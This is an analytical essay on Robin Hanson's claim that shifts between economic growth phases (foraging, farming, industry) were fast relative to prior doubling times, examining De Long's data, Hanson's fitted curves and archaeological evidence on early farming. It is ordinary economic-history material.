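# How quickly economies moved between growth phases: the agricultural and industrial revolutions as evidence

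## Growth phases and the claim about the shifts between them

World product, also called gross world product, is the market value of everything people produce in a year. It appears to have grown in three phases: very slowly while people lived by foraging, faster once they took up farming, and much faster since the Industrial Revolution. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argues that each shift between phases took less time than the economy had needed to double in the earlier phase. He and others infer that another shift, if one comes, could also be abrupt by the standards of the people living through it. Forecasters have used the pattern to judge how suddenly artificial intelligence might change the economy.

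### Output, growth rates and doubling times

A quantity that grows by a constant percentage each year doubles in a constant time, equal to the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.693) divided by the growth rate. The economic historian Bradford De Long, whose figures underlie most of this debate, estimates that world population grew by an average of 0.07% a year between 5000 BC and 1345, in the expanded text of his estimates published by Equitable Growth (2014). At that rate, population doubles every 990 years (0.693 / 0.0007). For a modern comparison, De Long's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C. – Present* (1998) shows world output rising from about $4.1 trillion in 1950 to $41 trillion in 2000, in 1990 prices. That tenfold rise is 3.3 doublings in fifty years, or one every 15 years.

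The older figure measures population, while the modern one measures output. Population can stand in for output as long as extra output leads to more people, a mechanism economists name after Thomas Malthus. Suppose farmers find a better way to plough. Food per person rises, more children survive, and the larger population divides the larger harvest until each person is back near subsistence, the income at which births roughly balance deaths. De Long infers from population growth rates that most of history worked this way. European settlers in the Americas, who had ample food and land, grew in number by 2.5% a year, doubling about every generation. World population grew only 0.07% a year, and he concludes that scarcity was holding it down.

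This is an odd way to obtain data. De Long writes in the Equitable Growth text that "lacking data, we can make data up out of thin air". Skeletons provide a partial check. Adult men in the preindustrial past averaged about 63 inches in height, compared with 69 inches both today and among foragers just before farming. The heights support the idea that farmers were poor. They also suggest that farmers ate worse than the foragers before them, so income per person was not perfectly flat across the arrival of farming.

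People did not always live at subsistence. Asterisk's *GDP: We Really Don't Know How Good We Have It* describes how the historians Scheidel and Friesen reconstructed the Roman economy from sparse evidence, including a single wheat price for all of Roman Egypt. They estimated income at the equivalent of 680 kg of wheat per person a year, or 1.7 times the subsistence level of about 390 kg. Assuming subsistence income would therefore produce an error of less than one doubling. The farming phase contained seven or eight doublings, so an error of that size barely changes the phase's average doubling time. It would matter more when dating a change that took only a century or two.

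Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, applies the Malthusian idea by measuring world product as the number of people it could support at subsistence. For most of history this number is close to the actual population. In De Long's preferred series, income per person rose by half between one million BC and 1500, while population rose 3,400-fold. The two measures diverge after 1800. By 2000 there were 6.3 billion people, but dividing that year's output by the income per person at the start of De Long's series gives about 446 billion. Part of the gap comes from a judgement call by De Long, who multiplies the growth of income since 1800 by an extra factor of four to allow for goods that did not exist before. Without this adjustment the figure falls to about 113 billion, and the doubling time of world product for 1950–2000 lengthens from 15 years to about 18.

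### The three phases

Hanson took De Long's series, replaced the oldest population figures with newer ones, and fitted a curve made of successive periods of steady exponential growth, which he calls "growth modes". David Roodman, writing for Open Philanthropy, credits Hanson as the first to study economic output, not just population, over such a long span. The growth rates in the table follow from the doubling times.

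| Phase | Doubling time | Growth per year | Doublings of world product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | about 224,000 years | 0.0003% | 8.9 |
| Farming | about 909 years | 0.08% | 7.6 |
| Industry | about 15 years (observed) | 4.6% | more than 9 by 2000 |

These numbers vary widely in quality. Hanson shows the arithmetic for foraging in *Economics Of The Singularity*, an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. About 10,000 proto-humans lived two million years ago, and about 4 million people lived at the start of farming. A 400-fold rise is between eight and nine doublings, so each took nearly a quarter of a million years if growth was steady. The evidence that it was steady is thin. Hanson has only one estimate between the endpoints, half a million people around 750,000 BC, which is close to what steady growth would produce.

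De Long himself has used a different number for farming. In a later essay, *Ensorcelled by þe Devil of Malthus*, he says that population took 1,500 years to double between 3000 BC and AD 1500, but his 1998 population table gives a doubling time of about 910 years for the same period.

The industrial doubling time of 15 years now looks a little short. In *Hyperbolic growth*, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, lists the successive doublings of world output since the year 0, using De Long's series without the adjustment for new goods. The doubling that ended in 1975 took 15 years, the one that ended in 1995 took 20, and the next was taking longer than 20. The 15-year figure is the one Hanson observes. His preferred model gives the industrial mode a doubling time of 6.3 years, but only because it treats the present as the middle of a long, unfinished shift.

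Dividing the record into three phases is also a choice. In *Enlarging the Bounds of Human Empire*, De Long places a separate age between farming and modern growth, from 1500 to 1870. He puts annual growth at 0.03% before that age, 0.2% during it and 2% after it. These rates do not match those in the table because he is tracking the value of human knowledge. In Hanson's scheme, much of that age is the shift from farming to modern growth.

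There is no good second series to check the first against. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), part of the background notes to the longtermist book *What We Owe the Future*, finds only two serious attempts to estimate world output over the long run, De Long's and the Maddison Project's. Both rely on the same 1978 atlas of population history for the early centuries. Angus Maddison drew on it heavily for dates before 1500, and De Long's population figures come from the economist Michael Kremer, who used the atlas for dates back to 10,000 BC. Ben Garfinkel, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's figures between 10,000 BC and 400 BC to what he calls "a single speculative paragraph". Growth rates differ by a factor of about 250 between the first two phases and about 60 between the next two, so even large errors would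 leave three different growth rates, but the lengths of the shifts are more sensitive to such errors.

### How Hanson and Erdil word the claim

We can compare the different versions of the claim by dividing the length of a shift by the doubling time of the phase before it. We call the result the transition ratio. Every version puts this ratio below 1, but they differ on how far below.

Hanson states the claim most loosely when speaking. In a talk titled *The Age of Em*, after his book, he says that the transitions "took less than the previous doubling time", and in an interview that Fox Business published as *What the History of Humanity's 3 Great Accelerations Suggests About the Next One* (2016), he says they fell "within a previous doubling time". He makes a stronger claim in writing. The book *The Age of Em* (2016) says each transition lasted "much less" than a doubling time, as does the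 IEEE Spectrum article, which also gives rough lengths of a few millennia for the arrival of farming and a few centuries for industry. The strictest version is in his blog post *Flexible Law Wins*, which says growth rates jump "within a quarter of a previous doubling time".

The shift to farming took a few millennia, which satisfies every version of the claim, since one doubling of the foraging economy took 224,000 years and a quarter of that is 56,000. The shift to industry took "a few centuries". One doubling of the farming economy took 909 years, and a quarter of that is 227. A few centuries is well under 909 years, but it is under 227 only if "a few" means two. Three centuries would be 0.33 of a doubling time, so the strict version would fail for industry.

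Hanson also says in the same blog post that doubling times fell by "over a factor of 150" at each transition. The fall from 224,000 years to 909 is a factor of about 246, which fits, but the fall from 909 years to 15 is a factor of only about 60. Getting near 150 for industry requires the fitted doubling time of 6.3 years, and the world economy has never grown that fast for any length of time. If the shift ends at 6.3 years, it is still going on, and it has already lasted longer than a quarter of a farming-era doubling on any usual date for the start of the Industrial Revolution. The strict claim about speed therefore needs the shift to end at a doubling time of 15 years, which is too slow to give a factor of 150. In the 2016 interview, Hanson says "50 or more times faster", which avoids the problem.

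The forecaster Ege Erdil makes a more cautious version of the claim in *Phase Transitions and AGI*, an essay for the forecasting site Metaculus. He uses order-of-magnitude doubling times of about 100,000 years for foraging, 1,000 for farming and 10 for industry, each give or take a factor of two. He puts the shift to farming at about 1,000 years and the shift to industry at about 200, so the ratios of each shift's length to the previous phase's doubling time are 0.01 and 0.2. Allowing for his factor of two on the farming doubling time, the ratio for industry could be from 0.1 to 0.4. Erdil also considers a foraging phase ten times shorter than Hanson supposes, with a doubling time of about 10,000 years. This raises the ratio for farming to 0.1, which is still small. He does not commit to a fraction, but concludes that such shifts can happen "surprisingly quickly compared to the pace of the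 changes" that people in the earlier phase were used to.

Both men divide by the average doubling time of the whole earlier phase. This is a reasonable convention, but it makes the claim look somewhat stronger because growth had picked up before industry arrived. On Christiano's list, the doubling that ended in 1570 took about 600 years. Dividing Erdil's 200-year shift by that figure gives a ratio of a third.

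### Why the doubling time is the yardstick

People's sense of normal change comes from the growth phase they live in, and the phase's doubling time summarises that pace. The world economy grew by about 0.02% over a forager's sixty-year life and by about 5% over a farmer's. Someone born in 1940 saw world output rise nearly fourteenfold by 2000, on De Long's preferred figures. A transition ratio below 1 means that the old trend would not have doubled the economy in the time it took growth to speed up sixtyfold or more. At a ratio of a quarter, the old trend would have added 19%. Planning around the old trend worked well for most of a phase, but someone who did so just before a shift began would have been badly wrong within a period that seemed short by the old standard.

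A "sudden" shift in this sense can therefore last longer than a human life. Two hundred years is about eight generations, and no one lived through the whole of the shift to industry, let alone the shift to farming. If the pattern continued, a shift out of the industrial phase would be much faster, because the economy now doubles every 15 or 20 years. Even the loosest version of the claim would put the whole change within one working life, and Hanson's strict version would put it at around five years. This is why the pattern interests people who think about AI. Erdil even defines transformative AI as a development in AI that sets off such a shift.

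### Speed, timing and size

Discussions of the pattern tend to mix up three questions: how fast a shift happens, how much faster the economy grows afterwards, and when the next shift will come. In the paragraph that contains the "quarter" wording, *Flexible Law Wins* claims that growth jumped within a quarter of a doubling time, that doubling times fell by a factor of over 150, and that, judging by the number of doublings in earlier phases, another transition is already overdue. These claims rest on different evidence, and any one of them could be wrong even if the others are right.

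Timing is the weakest part of the claim. The argument that the next shift is overdue rests on each phase seeming to have lasted a similar number of doublings, roughly seven to ten. Hanson tested his model by refitting it with only the data up to 1900. The refitted model's doubling time for industry was 6.4 years, almost the same as with the full data, but its date for the changeover moved from 2020 to about 2060. He concluded that estimates of timing were less reliable than estimates of growth rates, and in the Fox Business interview he advised listeners not to try to time the next shift.

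The size of a shift is the new phase's growth rate divided by the old one's, and people who agree about the past still disagree about how large the next shift would be. Dividing the present doubling time of 15 years by Hanson's factors of 60 and 250 gives about three months or three weeks; his own figure, in the IEEE Spectrum article, is somewhere between a week and a month. Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* calls that "a bit hard to swallow". Freethink's *AI can dramatically expand human agency* starts from the same three ages but expects only sustained double-digit growth, with a doubling time measured in years. Neither figure shows how long the economy would take to reach its new growth rate, since growth could triple over five years or rise a hundredfold over a century.

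The claim about speed is only about how long a shift takes relative to the doubling time before it. It could still be true if the next shift were three hundred years away, or if that shift only tripled the growth rate. But it depends on the dates chosen for the start and end of a shift, and for the industrial shift, the candidate lengths range from Erdil's 200 years to the 370 years that De Long counts as an age of its own.

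## Defining and modelling the length of a transition

Estimates of how long the shift to industry took differ because researchers chose its start and end dates by judgement. One alternative is to fit a curve to the record of world product, choose the growth rates that mark the start and end of the transition, and read the dates off the curve. Hanson's 2000 paper contains two such curves. It does not state the length of either transition, but both lengths can be calculated from its fitted values.

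### The start, the end and the divisor

Growth rates rise slowly over generations, so the length used in the transition ratio depends on how large a change counts as the start and how close to the new rate counts as the end. If growth rises from 0.08% a year to 4.6%, one observer might date the start to when it reaches 0.16%, twice the old rate. Another might wait until growth has covered a tenth of the distance to the new rate, at about 0.5%, which is more than six times the old rate. With a gradual rise, those two dates can be centuries apart.

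The length of a transition also depends on which economy is measured. Hanson's claim is about world product. This total combines countries that industrialised at different times, so the change in it lasts longer than the change in any one country.

A transition's length can also be divided by the length of the whole earlier phase instead of by that phase's doubling time. In Hanson's preferred fit, farming dominated from 4856 BC to AD 2020, which is about 6,900 years or 7.6 doublings. A 200-year transition is 0.22 of a farming-era doubling time but only 0.03 of the farming phase. Either figure could be described as "short compared with the age of farming", though they differ more than sevenfold. Calling a transition short relative to the whole phase is a much weaker claim, since one lasting three doubling times would still be only 0.4 of the farming phase. Dividing by the doubling time also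 avoids the need for a start date, which for foraging is mostly guesswork.

### Fifty-four data points

Hanson removed the three figures in De Long's series for dates before 10,000 BC, which came from speculation that Edward Deevey published in 1960. He replaced them with two others. The older one rests on genetic evidence. The other, half a million people at 750,000 BC, was an estimate for some time between one million and 500,000 BC.

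The choice of date within the range makes some difference, but not a worrying one. At a doubling time of 224,000 years, a population of 10,000 in two million BC grows to about 480,000 by 750,000 BC. It would have reached about 220,000 at the early end of the range and just over a million at the late end. A bigger limitation is that 52 of the 54 points fall in the last 12,000 years. The series has no points between 750,000 BC and 10,000 BC, so it cannot show any burst of growth followed by a collapse in that period.

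The later figures have a different weakness. De Long had no income estimates for dates before the nineteenth century, so he inferred them from population growth. According to his text at Equitable Growth, he used the relation between the two from the early nineteenth century to the Second World War, when each extra percentage point of annual population growth went with an extra $1,165 of income per person. For earlier centuries, a rise in population growth from 0.1% to 0.5% a year therefore adds about $470 to estimated income. Output in the series speeds up early in the shift to industry partly because population growth does, so the income figures are not an independent check on when the change began.

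A reader of Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias asked more generally how far the people who made these estimates had already assumed exponential growth. The question is fair for foraging, because the genetic study behind the earliest figure only failed to reject exponential growth between two million BC and 10,000 BC, which is much weaker than finding it.

### The two fitted curves

Hanson's simpler curve models world product as the sum of several quantities, each growing at its own constant rate from the start. The slowest-growing quantity starts out largest and makes up nearly all of the total until a faster one overtakes it. Hanson chose the starting sizes and growth rates that minimised the squared differences between the logarithms of the curve and the data. A sum of three terms fitted the data visibly badly. Four terms reduced the average error to 1.8%, but the fourth was a phase with a doubling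 time of 58 years that matches no familiar period of history, and Hanson labelled it "??" in his table.

He concluded that the extra term was there only because a plain sum cannot bend slowly enough between farming and industry. So he tried a curve with an adjustable bend, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) form, which economists use for combining inputs to production. It joins an old quantity x and a new quantity y as

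Y = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

The exponent a controls how sharply the faster-growing quantity takes over. At a = 1 the formula is the plain sum again. As a grows very large, world product approaches the larger of x and y, and the switch to the new growth rate becomes a sudden jump. As a approaches zero, the transition lengthens without limit. Hanson nested the formula so that foraging combines with farming under one exponent, and the result combines with industry under another.

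| Phase | Doubling time, four-term sum | Largest term from | Doubling time, CES fit | Midpoint of shift into it | Exponent a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | none | none |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC | 2.4 |
| "??" | 58 years | 1730 | none | none | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 0.094 |

Hanson takes an exponent above 1 to mean that the new way of living replaced the old one, and an exponent below 1 to mean that the two complemented each other. Farming and foraging competed for the same land and labour, so he finds an exponent of 2.4 reasonable for that transition. He expects a lower exponent for the transition to industry, because better farming freed workers for industry and farms adopted industrial techniques.

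The CES curve has three terms and two exponents, and the sum has four terms, so both have eight free parameters. The CES curve's total squared error is 8.5% smaller. If the 54 errors were independent, that would amount to odds of about 11 to 1 in its favour. But Hanson notes that the main errors look like swings lasting 500 to 1,500 years, so neighbouring points miss in the same direction, and the data contain far fewer than 54 independent pieces of evidence. With ten, the odds would be about 3 to 2. A comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* points out that any curve will "fit" if an error term absorbs its misses, and that the usual statistics assume independent errors, which most wrong models don't have. So the data give only a slight reason to prefer one of Hanson's curves to the other. This matters because the two curves give different lengths for the shift to industry.

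These figures come from Hanson's revision of May 2000. The abstract of the December 2000 revision describes the same pair of fits. In both versions, the transition to industry is the smoother one. The abstract says that each phase grew about a hundred times faster than the one before and multiplied world product by a few hundred. This agrees with the May table, where foraging multiplied world product by about 480 and farming by about 190.

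Hal Finney (2004) reposted Hanson's essay *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* to a mailing list. The essay, which refers readers to the later version, gives doubling times of about 225,000, 900 and six years and describes the industrial transition as "not over yet". The tone of the forecast changed most. The May text says the world economy is "likely" to see a dramatic change within a century, while the later text, as quoted in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, says "could". Neither the December abstract nor the essay gives the exponents, so the transition lengths calculated below are based on the May fit.

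### From the exponent to a length in years

None of the following lengths and ratios appears in Hanson's paper. They follow from his parameters in a few steps.

Let x grow at the old rate g1 and y at the new rate g2. The growth rate of world product is then a weighted average of the two:

growth = g1 + w(g2 − g1), where w = y^a / (x^a + y^a)

The weight w runs from 0, when growth is at the old rate, to 1, when it is at the new one. Because y/x grows exponentially at the rate g2 − g1, the quantity (y/x)^a grows exponentially at a(g2 − g1). This makes w follow a logistic curve, the S-shape that also describes an epidemic spreading through a population:

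w = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(g2 − g1)(t − t0)))

Here t0 is the midpoint, the date at which x and y are equal. A logistic curve never quite touches 0 or 1, so the clock needs cut-offs. A common choice is 10% and 90%. The weight is 10% when (y/x)^a equals one ninth, and 90% when it equals nine. Between those dates it has to rise 81-fold, and at its growth rate this takes

length = 2 ln 9 / (a(g2 − g1))

Dividing by the old doubling time, ln 2 / g1, and writing k for the speed-up factor g2/g1, gives

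transition ratio = 6.34 / (a(k − 1))

The 6.34 is just the number of doublings in an 81-fold rise.

For farming, k is 224,000 / 909, or about 246, and a is 2.4. The transition lasts about 2,400 years, from roughly 6060 BC to 3650 BC, and the ratio of its length to the earlier doubling time is 0.01. For industry, k is 909 / 6.3, or about 144, and a is 0.094. The transition lasts about 430 years, from 1806 to 2234, so it ends more than two centuries from now, and the ratio is 0.47.

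The next table shows how much the cut-offs matter.

| The clock runs while growth goes from | Farming | Industry |
|---|---|---|
| 25% to 75% of the way to the new rate | 1,200 years, ratio 0.005 | 210 years, ratio 0.24 |
| 10% to 90% of the way | 2,400 years, ratio 0.01 | 430 years, ratio 0.47 |
| twice the old rate to 90% of the way | 4,200 years, ratio 0.02 | 700 years, ratio 0.77 |

In the bottom row, the transition starts a tenth of the way from the old growth rate to the new one, which is late because the gap between them is so large. By 1806, on this curve, world product was already growing at about 1.2% a year, some 15 times the farming rate. Someone used to the farming economy could reasonably have seen a new world long before then. Growth had already doubled by about 1537, and counting from then makes the transition seven centuries long. The ratio is still below 1, so the loose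 version of Hanson's claim holds in every row. His strict version, a quarter of a doubling time, holds for industry only in the top row, which leaves out half of the change.

Reading transition lengths directly off Hanson's main graph, without the formula, would be misleading because the graph plots time as the logarithm of the years remaining until 2050. When someone asked why the earlier transitions seemed to level off and the latest did not, Hanson replied in a mailing-list message, *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, that this depended on the date chosen as the origin. The 2,400 years of the farming transition take up about 0.15 of a tenfold step on that axis, while the 255 years from 1715 to 1970 take up about 0.62, so the shorter interval looks about four times as long. The paper's other graph avoids this problem by plotting growth rates against the size of the economy, but its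 growth rates are noisy.

### Why a big speed-up gives a small ratio

The ratio depends on how much faster the new phase grows (k) and how sharply the change happens (a). It is small if either k or a is large. For both historical transitions, k is very large, which is the main reason the ratio is small.

In the plain sum, a = 1 and the two parts of the economy have no effect on each other. During the transition, the new part has to grow from a ninth of the old part's size to nine times its size. This 81-fold gain takes a little over six of the new part's doublings. If the new doubling time is a sixtieth of the old one, the ratio of the transition's length to the old doubling time is about 0.11. The transition is this short even though the new part grows at a constant rate throughout.

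The ratio would reach 1 only if the exponent fell to 0.044 for industry (k = 144) or 0.026 for farming (k = 246). At 0.026, the farming transition would last 224,000 years, about twenty times as long as the time since the first crops. The finding that both ratios are below 1 is therefore weak evidence of suddenness. It mostly reflects a speed-up in growth of a hundredfold or more, though it does rule out an extraordinarily drawn-out change. With a smaller speed-up, the ratio could easily be higher. At a = 1, it would be above 1 for any shift that raised growth less than about sevenfold, and 3.2 for a tripling.

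Dividing a transition's length by the new doubling time measures its suddenness separately from the speed-up. On Hanson's CES fit, the farming transition lasted 2.7 farming-era doubling times and the industrial transition lasts 68 industrial-era doubling times. These figures differ by a factor of about 25, which is the ratio of the transitions' exponents. The fit does not support Hanson's statement on Overcoming Bias that transitions between modes "are similar in their degree of suddenness". His 2000 abstracts and 2004 essay all describe the arrival of industry as the more gradual of the two, and the transition ratios, 0.01 and 0.47, differ by a factor of 44.

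An exponent as low as 0.094 also makes the model hard to interpret. Hanson suggests thinking of x and y as an old sector and a new one, with the new sector growing at its own steady pace inside the old until it takes over. This works well enough for farming. At the 10% mark, y is 40% as large as x, which could represent farmers already producing two fifths as much as foragers. For industry, the same calculation makes y one fourteen-billionth of x. World product in 1806 was equivalent to roughly a billion people at subsistence, so the "industrial sector" that was raising world growth fifteenfold in the model would have produced a few hundredths of what one person needs to live. Clearly, y does not measure the output of real factories. Hanson also warns against taking the labels literally, though his reason is that a midpoint in 2020 would mean much of today's non-farming economy still belongs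 to the "old" mode.

In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) raises the related objection that a sum of exponentials requires every phase to have been present from the start. The dynamics that produced farming and industry would have to have been under way among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago, at levels too small to detect until they had grown.

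Hanson suggests a more natural explanation, that a new mode may be impossible until the economy reaches some minimum size, density or level of technology. But then the new part would start from nothing on a particular date, and the long early tail of the logistic curve would have no basis. This would most undermine the start dates in the table, especially 1537, which comes entirely from that tail. Estimates for the middle of the transition are more reliable because the data constrain the curve directly there.

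### Whether the industrial transition is still under way

Half of the 430 years lies after 2020 and rests only on Hanson's CES curve, which has begun to overestimate growth. The curve puts growth in world product at about 5.5% a year at its midpoint in 2020, halfway between the farming rate of 0.08% and the eventual industrial rate of 11%. On Roodman's figures, world product doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing about 3.7% a year. On Hanson's curve, it would have doubled by 2013 and risen 2.7-fold by 2019.

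Part of this miss comes from measurement. Hanson's data include De Long's allowance for new goods, which adds about three quarters of a percentage point a year to growth between 1950 and 2000. Ordinary estimates of world product leave it out. Adding the same allowance after 2000 would bring growth to about 4.4% a year and the total rise to about 2.3-fold, so the curve would be about 17% too high by 2019 instead of 35%. A gap of that size after two decades does not refute a curve meant to cover two million years, particularly since Hanson reports swings of 500 years or more around it. Still, in the CES fit, growth keeps rising, while world growth in those two decades was no faster than in the half-century before.

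Hanson also fitted both his preferred CES curve and the four-term sum to the data up to 1900, and the sum forecast the next century better. World product rose 37-fold over that century. The four-term sum, with its unexplained extra phase, forecast a 35-fold rise. The CES curve forecast only 22-fold, because it put the midpoint of the transition some 40 years later than the fit to the full data does. Fitted to the full data, the CES curve follows the twentieth century well, implying a rise of about 40-fold, but its 2000 fit forecast growth that was too fast for the following two decades. The 1900 and 2000 fits agree closely on the final doubling time, but this may only show that the formula tends strongly towards a particular value.

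Hanson offers one piece of outside evidence for the final rate. If a fast-growing sector was present inside the old economy, something should have been doubling every six to fifteen years well before the total economy did. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world product took about a century to double, and the number of engineers in the United States has doubled every ten. This suggested to him that organised science might distinguish the industrial phase. The match is weak, as he says. Journals doubled only every 30 years between 1650 and 1750, whereas the new sector in the model grows at a constant rate throughout. "Important" discoveries doubled every 20 years, so the choice of measure could support almost any doubling time from ten years to twenty. Hanson gets to six only by supposing that even broader kinds of scientific activity grow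 faster than the ones he lists.

An alternative keeps the CES curve but sets the industrial growth rate at the 4.6% a year of 1950–2000 instead of the fitted 11%, which has not yet occurred. The curve is a tenth of the way to the 4.6% rate in about 1715 and nine tenths of the way in about 1970, so the transition takes 255 years and the ratio is 0.28.

The four-term sum gives nearly the same answer. Under the same 10% and 90% rule, its growth rate moves from the farming level to the industrial level between about 1696 and 1961, which is 265 years, or 0.31 of its 860-year farming doubling time. A figure of about 0.3 is better founded than 0.47 because two differently built curves agree to within a decade or so when neither is also used to describe the future. For the transition to farming, the sum gives a longer period than the CES fit, about 5,500 years against 2,400, but the ratio to the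 preceding doubling time is still only 0.02.

### The unexplained 58-year phase

The four-term sum can give a smaller number. The unnamed phase is the largest term from 1730 to 1903. If that whole interval counts as the transition, it lasted 173 years and the ratio is 0.2, which satisfies even Hanson's strict wording. That duration is also close to Erdil's 200-year estimate, though he did not derive his figure this way.

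The interval from 1730 to 1903 misses much of the change. On the four-term curve, growth is already 0.64% a year in 1730, eight times the farming rate, and 2.7% in 1903, a little over half its eventual rate. The dates mark when one term in the sum overtook another, which happens in the middle of each change. Between them, growth goes only from about 12% to about 58% of the way to the industrial rate. A ratio of 0.2 therefore measures the steep part of the change and belongs with the 25%-to-75% row of the earlier table.

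A more serious problem arises if the 58-year term is a real phase of growth, such as a commercial or early industrial age, because the shift to industry then becomes two transitions. The first, from farming to the 58-year phase, sped growth up about 15-fold and has a ratio of 0.46 under the 10% and 90% rule. The second, from the 58-year phase to the 15-year phase, sped growth up only about fourfold and took some 128 years, or 2.2 times the doubling time of the phase before it. The claim that transitions take less than one earlier doubling would then be false in one case out of three.

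Hanson replies that the term only corrects for a curve that bends too quickly, and the curve partly supports this. The two shifts overlap, because the shift into modern growth begins around 1839 and the shift out of farming is not complete until about 1927. Growth never settles at the 1.2% a year that a 58-year doubling time implies. It rises from 0.9% in 1800 to 1.4% in 1850 and keeps rising. Without a period of steady growth, this hardly counts as a phase. But the same objection applies to the industrial phase of the CES fit, which has not reached its steady rate either.

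## The shift from foraging to farming

In Hanson's fitted curve, growth in world product rose from the foraging rate to the farming rate between about 6060 BC and 3650 BC. The curve rests on population totals that are largely guesswork, so it needs to be checked against plant remains, cemeteries and radiocarbon dates, which give evidence of when people began to farm and how their numbers responded. Some of this evidence also casts doubt on the foraging doubling time, the other half of the transition ratio. Foragers in several places seem to have doubled their numbers about every 1,700 years, compared with Hanson's estimate of 224,000.

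### From wild cereals to farming villages

The shift to farming is best documented in Southwest Asia. The last ice age ended with a cold, dry spell, the Younger Dryas, which was over by about 9650 BC. Shortly afterwards the region's nomadic foragers settled down, according to *Reticulated Origin of Domesticated Emmer Wheat Supports a Dynamic Model*. Archaeologists traditionally associate the start of farming there with eight founder crops, three of them cereals: einkorn wheat, emmer wheat and barley.

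Wild cereals sow themselves when their ripe ears shatter and drop grain on the ground. A domesticated ear holds its grain until someone threshes it. This would be a handicap in the wild, but it is an advantage in a field, where next year's crop grows from the grain people carried home. Researchers can therefore track domestication by measuring the share of non-shattering ears in successive layers of a site. In wheat and barley, non-shattering ears and larger grains evolved over 3,000 to 4,000 years, starting in the tenth millennium BC, according to work by the archaeobotanist Dorian Fuller and others summarised in *On the Origins and Dissemination of Domesticated Sorghum and Pearl Millet*. Rice in China also took millennia to stop shattering.

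The end of domestication is hard to date because grain size can keep changing long after all the plants are non-shattering. *Millets, dogs, pigs and permanent settlement* reports that millet grains in northern China were still getting larger between 4000 and 2000 BC. Other crops were domesticated later and by a different route. In *Commensal domestication pathways amongst plants*, Fuller, Denham and colleagues (2025) describe how rye began as a weed in fields of other crops. *When half is more than the whole* argues that domestication was quicker. It treats larger seeds as an improvement that came after domestication, and questions how researchers sort ancient ears into shattering and non-shattering. If that is right, the estimate of 3,000 to 4,000 years for domestication is too long, but this would not settle when the human population began to grow.

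Farming spread from southwest Asia into Europe, and modellers treat this spread as a moving front. In the simplest formula, the front moves at 2√(rD), where r is the farmers' population growth rate and D measures how widely people scatter from where they were born. *Space Competition and Time Delays in Human Range Expansions* took r from small populations settling empty land, such as those of Pitcairn and Tristan da Cunha, and D from the Majangir, a farming people in Ethiopia. The usual estimate of the front's speed in Europe is about one kilometre a year. Farming reached Britain and Denmark around 4000 BC, some 5,500 years after the first cultivation in southwest Asia.

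The change could be much faster in any one place. On the Japanese island of Kyushu, population growth shifted markedly about 100 years after the earliest evidence of rice farming, according to *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models*. In the central Mediterranean, 5,263 radiocarbon dates from 1,330 sites show little activity until about 6150 BC, then growth to a peak around 5550 BC. A decline followed that lasted a thousand years, until about 4500 BC, according to *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics*.

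### Which interval counts as the transition

Hanson's claim is about the growth of world product, so neither the domestication of wheat nor the 600-year surge in the central Mediterranean is itself the transition. Plants in one region could change for three thousand years while world population hardly grew, and other regions surged at other times. Different populations also adopted and abandoned parts of the Neolithic way of life at different times, a point that *Climate change, sea level rise, and the agricultural revolution* (2026) cites from the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow.

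The transition should be timed from when there were enough farmers to affect world growth, some time after the first cultivation. Hanson points out that farming populations seem to have grown for several millennia before his midpoint of 4856 BC, which fits his picture of a new economy expanding inside an old one. His parameters can be used for a rough check. If farming grew at its own constant rate and equalled foraging in 4856 BC, then in 9500 BC it was about 3% as large as foraging. With four million people in the world, that is about 120,000 people, a believable number for the early cultivators of southwest Asia, though no count of them exists.

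*Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers* found a similar threshold with a different method, fitting a model of the two groups to radiocarbon dates from Denmark, Iberia and Japan. The fitted starting ratio of farmers to foragers was about 0.14 in all three, and the harm to foragers became noticeable at ratios of about 0.1 to 0.2. On Hanson's curve, farming is at 40% of foraging when the growth rate is a tenth of the way to its new level, so this evidence suggests that people's lives began to change somewhat before world growth did.

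Wheat and barley took from about 9500 BC to 6000 BC to become fully domesticated, and world growth then took another 2,400 years to reach the farming rate. For world product, 2,400 years is a reasonable estimate of the transition's length, and 5,500 years is a reasonable upper limit. The upper limit matches both Hanson's four-term sum and the time from first cultivation until farming reached north-west Europe. Erdil's estimate of 1,000 years seems short for the world, though it would suit a single region.

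### Estimating prehistoric populations

The oldest method of estimating past populations is educated guesswork. Researchers estimate how many people a landscape could feed, or how many lived at known sites, and scale up. The results can look more exact than they are. The *Climate change* paper starts from HYDE, a database that assigns people to squares about nine kilometres across, back to 12,000 years ago. Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020), in *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?*, warn that researchers have usually assumed the prehistoric part of world population curves instead of inferring it from data. Even for the well-studied early farmers of the Cucuteni-Trypillia culture in eastern Europe, *Productivity of pre-modern agriculture in the Cucuteni-Trypillia area* (2015) quotes a judgement that producing precise population figures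 is "a most hazardous undertaking".

Past population sizes can be estimated from the DNA of living people. Two lineages are more likely to share an ancestor in a given century if the population was small, so the rate at which lineages merge indicates its size. The method covers periods that left few remains, but its resolution is coarse. *Agriculture driving male expansion in Neolithic Time* (2013) used points 300 to 800 years apart. A 2,400-year transition would contain between three and eight of them, enough to detect it but hardly enough to trace its shape. The same study measured growth from the lowest population in the period just before each expansion, which tends to give a higher rate than an average over the whole earlier period.

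Counts of radiocarbon dates offer better resolution. Larger populations leave more charcoal, bones and nutshells, so the number of dated samples from each century should rise and fall with the number of people. Each date is a range of probable years, and researchers add the ranges into a single curve that shows a region's relative population over time, but not its absolute size.

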